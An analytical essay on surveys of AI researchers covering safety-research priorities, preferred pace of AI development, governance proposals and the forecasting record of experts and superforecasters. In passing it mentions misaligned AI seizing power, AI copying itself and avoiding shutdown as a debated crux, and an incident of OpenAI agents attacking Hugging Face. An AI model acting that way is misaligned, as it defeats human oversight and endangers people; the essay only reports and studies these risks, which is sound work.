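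In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also asked machine-learning researchers about the priority of safety research, but they described it more narrowly and didn't include policy research. A change between their survey and a round of ESPAI could therefore reflect what respondents counted as safety research as well as how much of it they wanted.

### More than what, and instead of what?

Respondents say whether they want more safety research than there is now, without being told how much there is. Suppose one researcher believes that 1% of AI research is about safety and would like it to be 2%, so she answers "more". Another believes it is already 10% and would like it to be 8%, so he answers "less", although he wants four times as much safety research as she does. If both learned that the true figure was, say, 5%, they might swap answers.

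The same difficulty affects the comparison over time. Safety research has grown since 2016, so someone who says "more" today is asking for more than someone who said it then. If respondents have noticed the growth, a steady 70% means the amount of safety research they want has kept rising along with the amount being done. If they haven't, it could just mean they still picture the field as it was years ago.

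Respondents also don't have to say what society should cut to pay for more safety research. It could be other AI research, other science, or something unrelated to science, and each respondent can imagine whichever cut they mind least. Few scientists will say that research that sounds serious should have lower priority, and only 8% of respondents said so about safety research in 2023. Many would probably also have asked for more research on batteries or malaria.

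Asking about the value of working on Russell's problem today comes closer to measuring what respondents would give up for such work, because they have to compare it with other problems in AI. In that comparison, 31% favoured the work, whereas 70% wanted more safety research. The figures differ partly because Russell's problem is only one part of safety research. The comparison itself could well explain some of the gap, but measuring how much would require asking both questions about the same kind of research.

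A stricter survey question would ask respondents to divide 100 units of funding among named areas, including their own. They could then give more to safety only by giving less to something else, and their answers would show how much more funding they wanted safety to get.

### Where safety specialists would put the next resources

People who work on safety have also been trying to set priorities through joint documents and questionnaires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a joint document rather than a survey. It began as research proposals collected from the International AI Safety Report and other recent attempts to set priorities. The organisers sent it to all conference participants and a steering committee of fourteen people, including Stuart Russell and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. They revised it several times in response to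 comments, and wanted the final text to express points of broad agreement among a diverse group of researchers.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is useful for finding out which research areas specialists regard as worthwhile. Dozens of researchers from universities and AI companies contributed, along with people from governments and civil society. But a survey is needed to find out which areas they would choose if they couldn't have them all. If half of the participants thought interpretability should come first and the other half preferred testing models for dangerous abilities, both would go on the list and readers wouldn't know about the disagreement.

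In February 2026, the 59 AI safety leaders whose risk estimates were much higher than other researchers' also answered questions about priorities. They rated whether the community working on existential risk should devote more or fewer resources to each of several areas "on the current margin", meaning compared with what it was already doing. The scale ran from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

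Respondents most wanted more work on stopping people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. This work got an average score of +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more of it. Work on making the long-term future go well, beyond avoiding a disaster, scored +0.51. Work on preventing misaligned AI systems from taking power for themselves, the aim of most alignment research, scored −0.14.

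Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on misaligned AI, even though their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 25%. This preference came almost entirely from those who expected artificial general intelligence after 2032, while those who expected it by then leaned towards spending more. This fits the idea that people put off alignment work when they think there is plenty of time, although the two groups may also differ in other ways.

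The score also reflects balance more than importance. This community has worked on misaligned AI for years and has given much less attention to dictatorships, so a member who thinks both are extremely important may still want to shift some effort towards dictatorships. One respondent explained that all of the listed issues deserved much more support than they had, and that their answers mainly reflected which ones were most neglected. ESPAI respondents, by contrast, were judging what society should do, so someone could consistently tell AI Impacts that society needs much more alignment research and tell the organisers of this survey that their own community already does enough of it.

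In a separate question, 58 of the leaders chose up to three fields, out of fourteen, that most needed significantly more resources. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research, which includes alignment, came tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people. The three-choice limit makes this result more informative than simply asking which fields need more resources, because respondents had to prioritize. But it understates support for any field that many people would have put fourth.

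These leaders may not represent safety specialists in general. One critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and that widely read memos circulated before the event had emphasised the danger of people seizing power with AI. The critic guessed that those invited represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. An organiser accepted that the group was selected for its focus on existential risk, but replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the participants themselves had voted for the most prominent memos.

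The critic also found the small negative score for misaligned AI unsurprising. Some respondents probably asked for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and so had to mark something down, most obviously the area that already received the most. If that is right, the −0.14 combines answers to two different questions, and telling everyone to assume a fixed budget would probably have lowered the scores for both misaligned AI and the other areas.

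The memos written for the event show that the leaders disagreed about alignment itself. Some thought the problem could be solved and that developers had already dealt with much of the worrying behaviour in recent models. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if the models were more capable. They also disagreed about whether AI systems could do most of the alignment research. Supporters considered this a workable strategy, while sceptics asked how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

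Respondents largely agreed that the field was short of talented people rather than money. At least one thought it much more important to attract experienced people who could found and run organisations than to train more beginners. That respondent was comfortable with most existing AI safety fellowships serving as internship programmes for the laboratories, but wanted the field to do more than that.

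## What researchers say about governing AI

The safety leaders who ranked advocacy and policy above technical research wanted governments and companies to behave differently. One part of that behavior is the pace of development, and AI Impacts asks its much larger group of authors which global pace over the next five years would make them feel most optimistic. Portfolio reports that in ESPAI 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

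As many respondents wanted AI development to speed up as wanted it to slow down. Half of the sample saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar loss of power. The share who wanted development to be "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%, but almost four times as many still wanted it faster.

### Why concern about risk doesn't settle the pace

Two researchers who each see a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone can give opposite answers when asked whether AI development should slow down. One might think a slower pace would halve the risk because safety research would have time to catch up. The other might think it would raise the risk to 12% because careful companies would slow down and reckless ones would overtake them.

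Even people who believe that slowing down helps have to weigh the benefit against the harm of waiting. If advanced AI would prevent ten million deaths a year from disease, for example, delaying it by five years would lead to 50 million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by five percentage points would save 400 million lives on average, so the delay would be well worth it. Cutting it by half a percentage point would save only 40 million, and the delay would do more harm than good. These figures are invented and leave out future generations, but they show that the decision depends on how much of the risk a slower pace would remove, rather than on how large the risk is. AI Impacts didn't ask for an estimate of that reduction in its question about pace.

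In public debate, people often object to slowing AI on the grounds that rivals won't slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury arguing that America can't pause because the Chinese won't. This argument shouldn't affect answers to ESPAI's question, which is about the global pace, so respondents can imagine everyone slowing down together. A third of respondents still preferred faster progress, although some may have been thinking of their own country.

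The question also has no answer for people who want the means to slow down but don't want to use them yet. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, described the same petition as a call to slow the release of the most advanced models, which is a stronger demand. Some signatories do want that. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down to survive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a signatory who wants the tools built but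 not yet used would probably have to choose "current pace" in ESPAI, alongside people who oppose building them at all.

### A poll after the summer of 2026

Cybernews polled 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026, less than three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. All the researchers had published or contributed to papers or preprints on AI and machine learning. According to Playtech, 39.2% wanted to slow the pace of frontier AI, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Playtech doesn't report how the rest answered, so the share who wanted to go faster could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

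Playtech reports in its headline that almost 40% of respondents want a slowdown, while Sandle writes that more than half favour slowing or stopping. Both are correct, because Sandle also counts those who want a pause, which brings the total to 55%. However, "stopping" omits that this group wanted the pause to be temporary.

The summer may have changed some researchers' minds, but the difference between this 55% and the 34% who preferred slower progress in ESPAI 2024 doesn't show that it did. With about 100 respondents, chance alone could move the 55% by ten percentage points in either direction, which isn't enough to close the gap. The way people came to take part could close it. If researchers who wanted to slow down or pause were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, a result of 55% would mean that only about 38% of the people Cybernews approached held that view.

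The two organisations also asked about different things. A researcher who wants faster progress in medical AI and slower progress in frontier models could have told AI Impacts "faster" in 2024 and Cybernews "slow down" in 2026. AI Impacts did not offer a pause as an answer. The pace of development may also have changed since 2024. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, concluded in November 2026 that development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If so, a researcher who was content with the 2024 pace would now have to ask for a slowdown to return to it.

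In the poll, 55% of participants wanted to slow down or pause, but only 29% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be negative. At least a quarter of participants must therefore have wanted to slow down or pause without expecting AI to turn out badly. They may think that a good outcome is likely but that more time would make it more likely.

Other surveys have asked about the two extremes, halting development and going as fast as possible. For its 2025 panel on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked researchers whether work towards AGI should halt until there is a way to control such systems fully. Most opposed a halt, but full control is a demanding condition, and a researcher can reject a halt and still want development to slow down. Tech Brew (2025) covered a survey in which four in ten AI researchers said that AI shouldn't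 be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured pushing ahead. The four in ten may include people who are happy with the present pace and don't want a slowdown.

| Survey | What respondents judged | Against speed | For the current pace | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, December 2024 | Global pace that would make them most optimistic | 34% slower | 29% | 34% faster |
| Survey covered by Tech Brew, 2025 | Whether to develop AI as quickly as possible | About 40% no | – | 29% yes |
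| Cybernews, October 2026 | Pace of frontier AI | 39.2% slow down, 15.7% pause | 25.5% | – |

### Trust, weapons and publication in 2019

In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, machine-learning researchers most trusted international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook. These answers are mainly of historical interest because the survey predates Anthropic and ChatGPT.

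The respondents overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They objected much less to other military work, especially logistics. Weapons work was easier to separate from other military work in 2019, when a team usually built a system for a single purpose. An army can now use one general model both to schedule deliveries and to help choose targets.

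A strong majority also wanted machine-learning institutions to review research for possible harms before publication. Frontier companies have since become much more secretive, apparently to protect their commercial advantage. The field has lost much of its openness without getting the review respondents wanted.

### Agreeing on what companies should do

In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed invited experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. They asked how far the experts agreed with each of a list of safety practices for AI companies, such as assessing risks before a release and letting outsiders audit models, and found broad agreement.

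The choice of invitees makes such a result likely. People who have worked on safety practices for AI companies are the obvious experts to ask about them, but they rarely think such work is unnecessary. People who think the idea of AGI is confused are unlikely to be invited.

Experts also give up nothing by agreeing, just as ESPAI respondents give up nothing by asking for more safety research. An engineer might agree that outsiders should audit each model, but change her mind if an audit took three months and a competitor released its own model in the meantime. To learn how strongly experts support audits, survey organisers could specify a delay and ask whether audits would still be worth it.

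Some of these practices have begun to enter law and company policy, but a short statement of a practice leaves much of the detail open. Mother Jones reports that requirements for independent audits are slowly taking shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models and giving early access to them.

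Even outsiders who are given access depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company producing a November report on the pace of its research, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. People who agree that outsiders should audit AI companies could still disagree about whether this arrangement counts as an audit. The difficult questions are who chooses the auditors, what they may see and who decides what they publish.

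### Red lines or transparency

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers said it amplifies all the other dangers, and in 17 they worried that regulation and human understanding would fall behind.

Field and colleagues picked people with work or views on the subject, so 20 out of 25 can't be read as 80% of AI researchers. They deliberately included sceptics, and only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

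The participants agreed about the danger but not about what to do about it. Field and colleagues asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. One proposal, from a meeting of scientists in Beijing, is that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Participants were divided on whether such limits would work, and even supporters saw serious difficulties.

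A limit on AI that is precise enough to enforce can still miss the danger. Suppose a government forbids companies to build models that score above 90% on a test of AI research skills. A company could keep its model at 89% and still automate most of its laboratory, while a harmless model might exceed the limit because its training data happened to contain the answers. Banning "AI that improves itself" wouldn't work much better, because programmers already use AI to speed up the software that AI runs on.

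Enforcement would also require checking what companies do inside their own data centres. A researcher at a frontier company called this "a nightmare", and others thought it would take an unjustifiable amount of surveillance. Limits are hard to time as well, because an early one can block useful work and a late one achieves nothing.

Many of those who doubted red lines preferred transparency, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all participants favoured measures of this kind, and in the body of the paper they count five who clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits. Both can be true, because a person can want reports and red lines together. But Field and colleagues also conclude that researchers were sceptical of red lines and preferred transparency. Their evidence doesn't fully support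 this, since participants were split on red lines and only five clearly preferred transparency. The counts are also rough, because one author devised the categories alone and the team used the language model Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts.

The case for transparency is strongest if companies keep their best systems to themselves. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to do this with models capable of AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. A company might prefer to use its limited computing power for its own research, or might not want to give competitors a tool that speeds up theirs. If companies do withhold these models, laws that apply only when a model is released would not cover the most capable ones.

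The split between companies and universities over explosive growth also matters for governance, because someone who expects automated research in two years will want rules sooner than someone who doubts it will ever work.

Working environments help to explain why company researchers and academics differ. Company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly, with encouragement from their leaders, whereas one doctoral student said that an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Neither group is easy to treat as neutral. Company staff have seen AI overcome several predicted barriers, but people who already believed in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics are freer from those pressures, but their culture rewards criticism, and they have seen AI fail to deliver on earlier promises.

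### Who should act

The experts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's Delphi study also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for dealing with each of the 24 risks, from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all of the risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, even though the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

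The experts rated each actor separately and could call both developers and governments primarily responsible, so the ratings don't show who should act first, or who should act if the other doesn't. One participant held governments even more responsible than companies, because protecting the public ultimately falls to them. Another placed primary responsibility on developers, who decide how the models work.

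The word "responsible" also covered a duty to act, the ability to act and a part in causing the harm. A regulator with no technical staff might have a clear duty to deal with misaligned AI but almost no ability to do so. An expert would have to combine all three into a single rating, so a 4 could mean that the regulator is well prepared or that it urgently needs to prepare.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that voluntary action by companies won't be enough, because a developer who slows down to make a model safer bears the cost alone, while everyone shares the benefit. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. The paper names regulation, liability and compulsory insurance as ways to make developers pay for more of the harm they cause.

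### What experts want and what they expect

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel, LEAP, whether governments would restrict dangerous AI models, not whether they should. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median estimates were 25% for 2028 and 75% for 2034. Superforecasters also gave 50% for 2030.

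This doesn't mean that half of the experts support such restrictions. A panellist who thinks they would be disastrous may still put the chance at 90%, and a longtime campaigner for them may put it at 10%.

Those who expected an early government restriction noted that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos model voluntarily, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also pointed to powers under the EU's AI Act due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction thought that voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate a product's use rather than its release.

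On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this as the event the panel had forecast, because Anthropic had already released the models. But AFP reported in The Straits Times that earlier in 2026 the government had cited national security to block the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the companies complied until it reversed the orders. If OpenAI's model was not yet public and national security counts as a safety ground, the event to which the panel gave even odds by 2030 may already have happened.

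News reports about governance surveys often don't distinguish clearly between what respondents want and what they expect. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign-policy experts what they expected AI governance to look like by 2035. More than 80% expected it to be fragmented, and only 5% thought that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI. Most of these experts aren't AI researchers, and their forecasts don't show which rules they would choose. An expert who distrusts central control might even welcome fragmentation.

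### Policy as the bottleneck

Many respondents most fear risks that alignment research can't prevent. Cybernews asked its participants to name the biggest risk from AI over the next ten years. According to Playtech, 37.9% chose deliberate misuse by people, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and 28.2% chose effects on society, such as the concentration of power in a few companies. Misaligned AI came third with 20.4%. So about two-thirds chose a danger that would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted. However, the question allowed only one choice, and many of these respondents may consider misalignment almost as serious.

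The Delphi panel estimated that pragmatic mitigations would lower the chance of a catastrophic outcome from misaligned AI by about eight percentage points, to 9%, and from reckless competition by about ten, to 7%. But each expert could assume different mitigations, including technical ones, so the reduction can't be credited to policy alone.

A respondent who thinks policy is the bottleneck may still want more technical research, because many policies depend on it. A government can't enforce a limit on automated AI research without a test that shows when a model has crossed it. Countries can't agree to slow down together unless each can check that the others are doing so. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" therefore asked for both technical and governance tools. A doctoral student in machine learning could help build these tools without moving into policy work. This would be safety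 research, although much of it wouldn't be alignment research in the narrow sense.

Alignment research and slowing AI development also depend on each other. If companies paused development for two years and nobody worked on alignment during the pause, they would resume with the same unsolved problem. And if researchers found a way to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend, but it made the systems more expensive to run, competing companies might not use it unless a law or agreement required all of them to.

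## Checking whether the respondents can forecast

Most of the opinions described so far depend partly on forecasts. A researcher who thinks machines are forty years away from doing original mathematics may feel free to leave alignment to the next generation. AI Impacts has collected forecast dates from researchers since 2016, and enough of those dates have passed to check how accurate the forecasts were.

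Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that specialists in other subjects have often forecast badly. The paper on the first round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, cites a long study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Grace and her co-authors hoped that AI would be easier to predict than politics, because progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very regular over long periods.

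### What researchers expected in 2016

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to try. Levermore (2023), for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, judged which of these tasks AI had mastered by February 2023. The results were mixed, as four of the tasks show.

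| Task | Even chance by, as forecast in 2016 | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | No |
| Write simple Python programs from a specification and examples | 2024 | Yes |
| Turn a short video of a scene into a realistic one from a new angle | 2028 | Yes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | No |

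Researchers overestimated progress in laundry robots and underestimated progress in software that writes code or makes videos. Levermore found the same pattern across the whole list, with AI advancing faster than expected in text and coding, and more slowly in robotics and game playing.

The forecast date for the Putnam is still 24 years away, but it already looks far too late. Grace and colleagues mention that a DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, was about 41% by the end of 2025. Respondents to ESPAI 2023 still expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems, but that order now seems doubtful.

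Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. For each event, they take the difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square it. For *n* events, the score is the average of these squares:

*B* = ((*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *o*ₙ)²) / *n*.

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers' median forecasts scored 0.21. Levermore then shifted every forecast later or earlier by a factor of 1.5, and both changes worsened the score. He also estimates that the researchers expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by February 2023, and by his count ten were. He concludes that the researchers did fairly well.

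The researchers forecast the number of tasks well, but were less accurate about which ones. Giving all 32 tasks the same 28% chance (nine divided by 32) would have scored 0.22, so their knowledge of individual tasks gained them almost nothing over a flat guess. They beat a random shuffle of their own forecasts, which scored 0.31, but a shuffle is easier to beat because it gives confident forecasts to the wrong tasks.

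The score is also rough. Levermore had to decide what counted as a good school essay or a good explanation of a game, and he estimated that between seven and fifteen tasks had been done. He couldn't see results that laboratories kept secret. In 2016, researchers gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being done within ten years. Those ten years ended in the summer of 2026, so a new count would be a much better test than his, which he made after six and a half years.

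Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared. Over the same period, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved earlier. This combination is odd, because a machine can't do everything before it can do each thing. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, with an average shift of one year earlier across all 32.

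The 2016 forecasts also differed greatly by where respondents had earned their first degree. Those who earned it in Asia gave HLMI an even chance within 30 years, and those who earned it in North America gave it an even chance within 74, which can't both be good estimates. Seniority and number of citations didn't predict a researcher's forecast, so trusting only the most eminent respondents would have given much the same answer.

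### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) partly to test whether people who forecast the near future well also forecast the distant future well. Participants answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Some of the answers would be known by 2024, others by 2030 or 2050, and the risk questions ran to 2100. The superforecasters among them had earned that name on questions that looked at most two years ahead.

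Participants worked in teams, writing out their reasons and arguing online. The institute paid bonuses to people who persuaded others and who correctly predicted what other participants would answer. It wanted to learn whether these two abilities could serve as early signs of a good long-range forecaster, because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then.

Few people changed their minds, despite the money. The format may be part of the reason. One participant wrote that a single early forecast took about 90 minutes, that feedback often arrived more than a week later, and that the team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted calls where people could explore each other's assumptions.

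The people best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence that the risks are low, because superforecasters outnumbered experts and gave lower estimates. A person with typical superforecaster views could therefore predict most other participants' answers just by assuming that they agreed.

In September 2025, the institute published its first results on accuracy. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. However, participants who did better on the settled questions didn't give clearly higher or lower estimates of long-run risk.

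The superforecasters' good general record is a common reason for preferring their low figures for AI. The first result weakens that reason, because they were further from the truth about AI than the specialists were. The second result makes it hard to use this against them, because accuracy about benchmarks wasn't associated with any particular view of extinction. Similarly, the institute had earlier found that the participants most worried about AI and those least worried agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run questions. The two groups mostly expected the same things over the next few years but drew different conclusions about the rest of the century.

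Neither group was a random sample. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Experts willing to spend months on such a project may have been unusually open to arguments about extinction.

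Other good forecasters may also disagree with the average superforecaster. Another commenter pointed to a few groups and individuals, including the forecasting group Samotsvety and the platform Metaculus, whose estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are higher than those of superforecasters. All had done very well in a separate forecasting competition two years running. The commenter admits that a handful of cases picked out by one blogger can't prove much.

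### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The institute's newer panel, LEAP, answers many questions about the next few years, so its record is growing quickly. In spring 2026, the institute asked the panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year. A model's 80% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes correctly 80% of the time. The longest when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

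Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' forecast was only 18 minutes higher, with seven months remaining. Because the record can't fall, the forecast can be right only if progress almost stops.

They also underestimated AI's progress in programming. The median expert expected AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming contests, but it has already reached 33%. The institute thinks its median expert is underestimating progress.

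A different group's forecasts came closer to the outcomes. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 respondents. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
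| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

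Predicting that a score of 2% would rise to about 40% within a year is impressive, but many respondents had help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open (AI Digest, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The model scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so anyone who answered after the announcement had much less to predict.

AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would have extremely bad results such as human extinction. They were far more worried than ESPAI's respondents, but this doesn't show that people who fear AI understand it better.

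In the survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. If anything, they did slightly worse, though the difference could be chance. Epoch AI explains that this isn't surprising, because two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much closer high scores bring machines to doing every job.

The AI Digest results aren't directly comparable with those of ESPAI or LEAP either. AI Digest asked for forecasts one year ahead, about scores that people can extrapolate from a chart. The 2016 ESPAI included questions about when AI would be able to fold laundry or write songs like Taylor Swift's, often with no earlier scores to go by. To find out which group forecasts best, someone would have to ask all three the same questions on the same day.

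Most of these groups have recently underestimated what AI can do, which gives someone choosing a career a reason to plan for earlier dates than the survey medians. How many years earlier is unclear, because one group's 2016 forecasts expected progress too late in mathematics and too early in robotics.

### How well informed ESPAI's respondents are

Forecasting HLMI and its effects requires more than knowledge of machine learning, and few respondents have studied the subject closely. In 2023, 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive.

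Some of the answers also look hasty. The probability that a task will be feasible by a given date can't fall as the date gets later, but about 200 of 2,752 respondents gave at least one set of answers in which it did. Grace and colleagues removed these answers before calculating the results, but less obvious mistakes will have remained.

Respondents also seem to underestimate how much they disagree. In 2023, 44% said their view on the date of HLMI differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher's, and only 10% said "a lot". The individual forecasts were spread so widely that many of the 44% must have been mistaken or have interpreted "not much" loosely.

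Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates on the extinction questions, with a median of 9% rather than 5%. Grace and colleagues report a far bigger difference on the effect of HLMI, where 71% of people who had thought a lot about it put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of people who had thought little about it. But another table in the same paper gives a median of 5% for respondents who had thought more. If both tables describe the same people, one must be wrong, because a group can't have a median of 5% when 71% of it answered more than 10%. The smaller difference is safer to quote.

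Even a large difference wouldn't show who is right, since worry may be the reason for the extra thought. A researcher can be correct that extinction won't happen without having read the arguments about it, and reading all of them doesn't rule out being persuaded by a bad one. But a lack of study does weaken the claim that thousands of experts have examined the danger and reached a conclusion, because most of them are giving an educated first impression.

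### From capabilities to catastrophe

People who forecast test scores can check their predictions within months and learn from their mistakes, but people who forecast human extinction can't. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and survival may be only weak evidence about who forecast better. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 20% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If humanity survives, the first will have given that outcome an 80% chance and the second 99.9%. Someone who had trusted both equally should then trust the second only a little more, at about 56% to 44%, even though their estimates of extinction differed by a factor of 200.

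Forecasting catastrophe also requires judging whether companies will release a dangerous system, whether governments will step in and whether the public will demand that they do, as well as what machines can do. AI Digest's forecasters predicted test scores well but were much worse at predicting how society would respond. They expected about half the revenue that the three companies reached, and three times as much public concern about technology as there was.

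They also misjudged the question closest to catastrophic risk. OpenAI rates how far its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median forecaster saw a 30% chance that this rating would rise from medium to high in 2025, and it did. According to Epoch AI, many had argued that models wouldn't invent new kinds of threat, which seems to have been right. But the rating could also rise if a model gave useful help to people with only basic training, and they hadn't expected this. One event doesn't refute a 30% forecast, but their reasoning was wrong in a way that benchmark scores wouldn't have corrected.

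Levermore looked for evidence on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones, and found none in either direction. XPT should provide some when its questions for 2030 and 2050 are settled.

### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried another approach. Two groups that disagree about 2100 may also disagree about what will happen by 2030, and the outcome could show which group is closer to the truth. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how the institute brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk and 11 people who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

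For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and discussed them in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds about the long-run risk.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
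| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Each group's estimate moved by a fifth towards the other's, but the concerned group's was still more than 160 times as high. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their estimates. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's case well. But one reader noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first point, that humanity will survive only if many things go right, some of which seem unlikely.

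The best cruxes did little better than the arguments. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute estimates that learning the answer in 2030 would narrow the 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 percentage points. The sceptics trust demonstrations more than theory, so a "yes" would worry them, while the concerned group would be reassured if several more years of progress passed without these abilities appearing. Economic growth and most ordinary advances in AI were poor cruxes, though people often argue about them in this debate.

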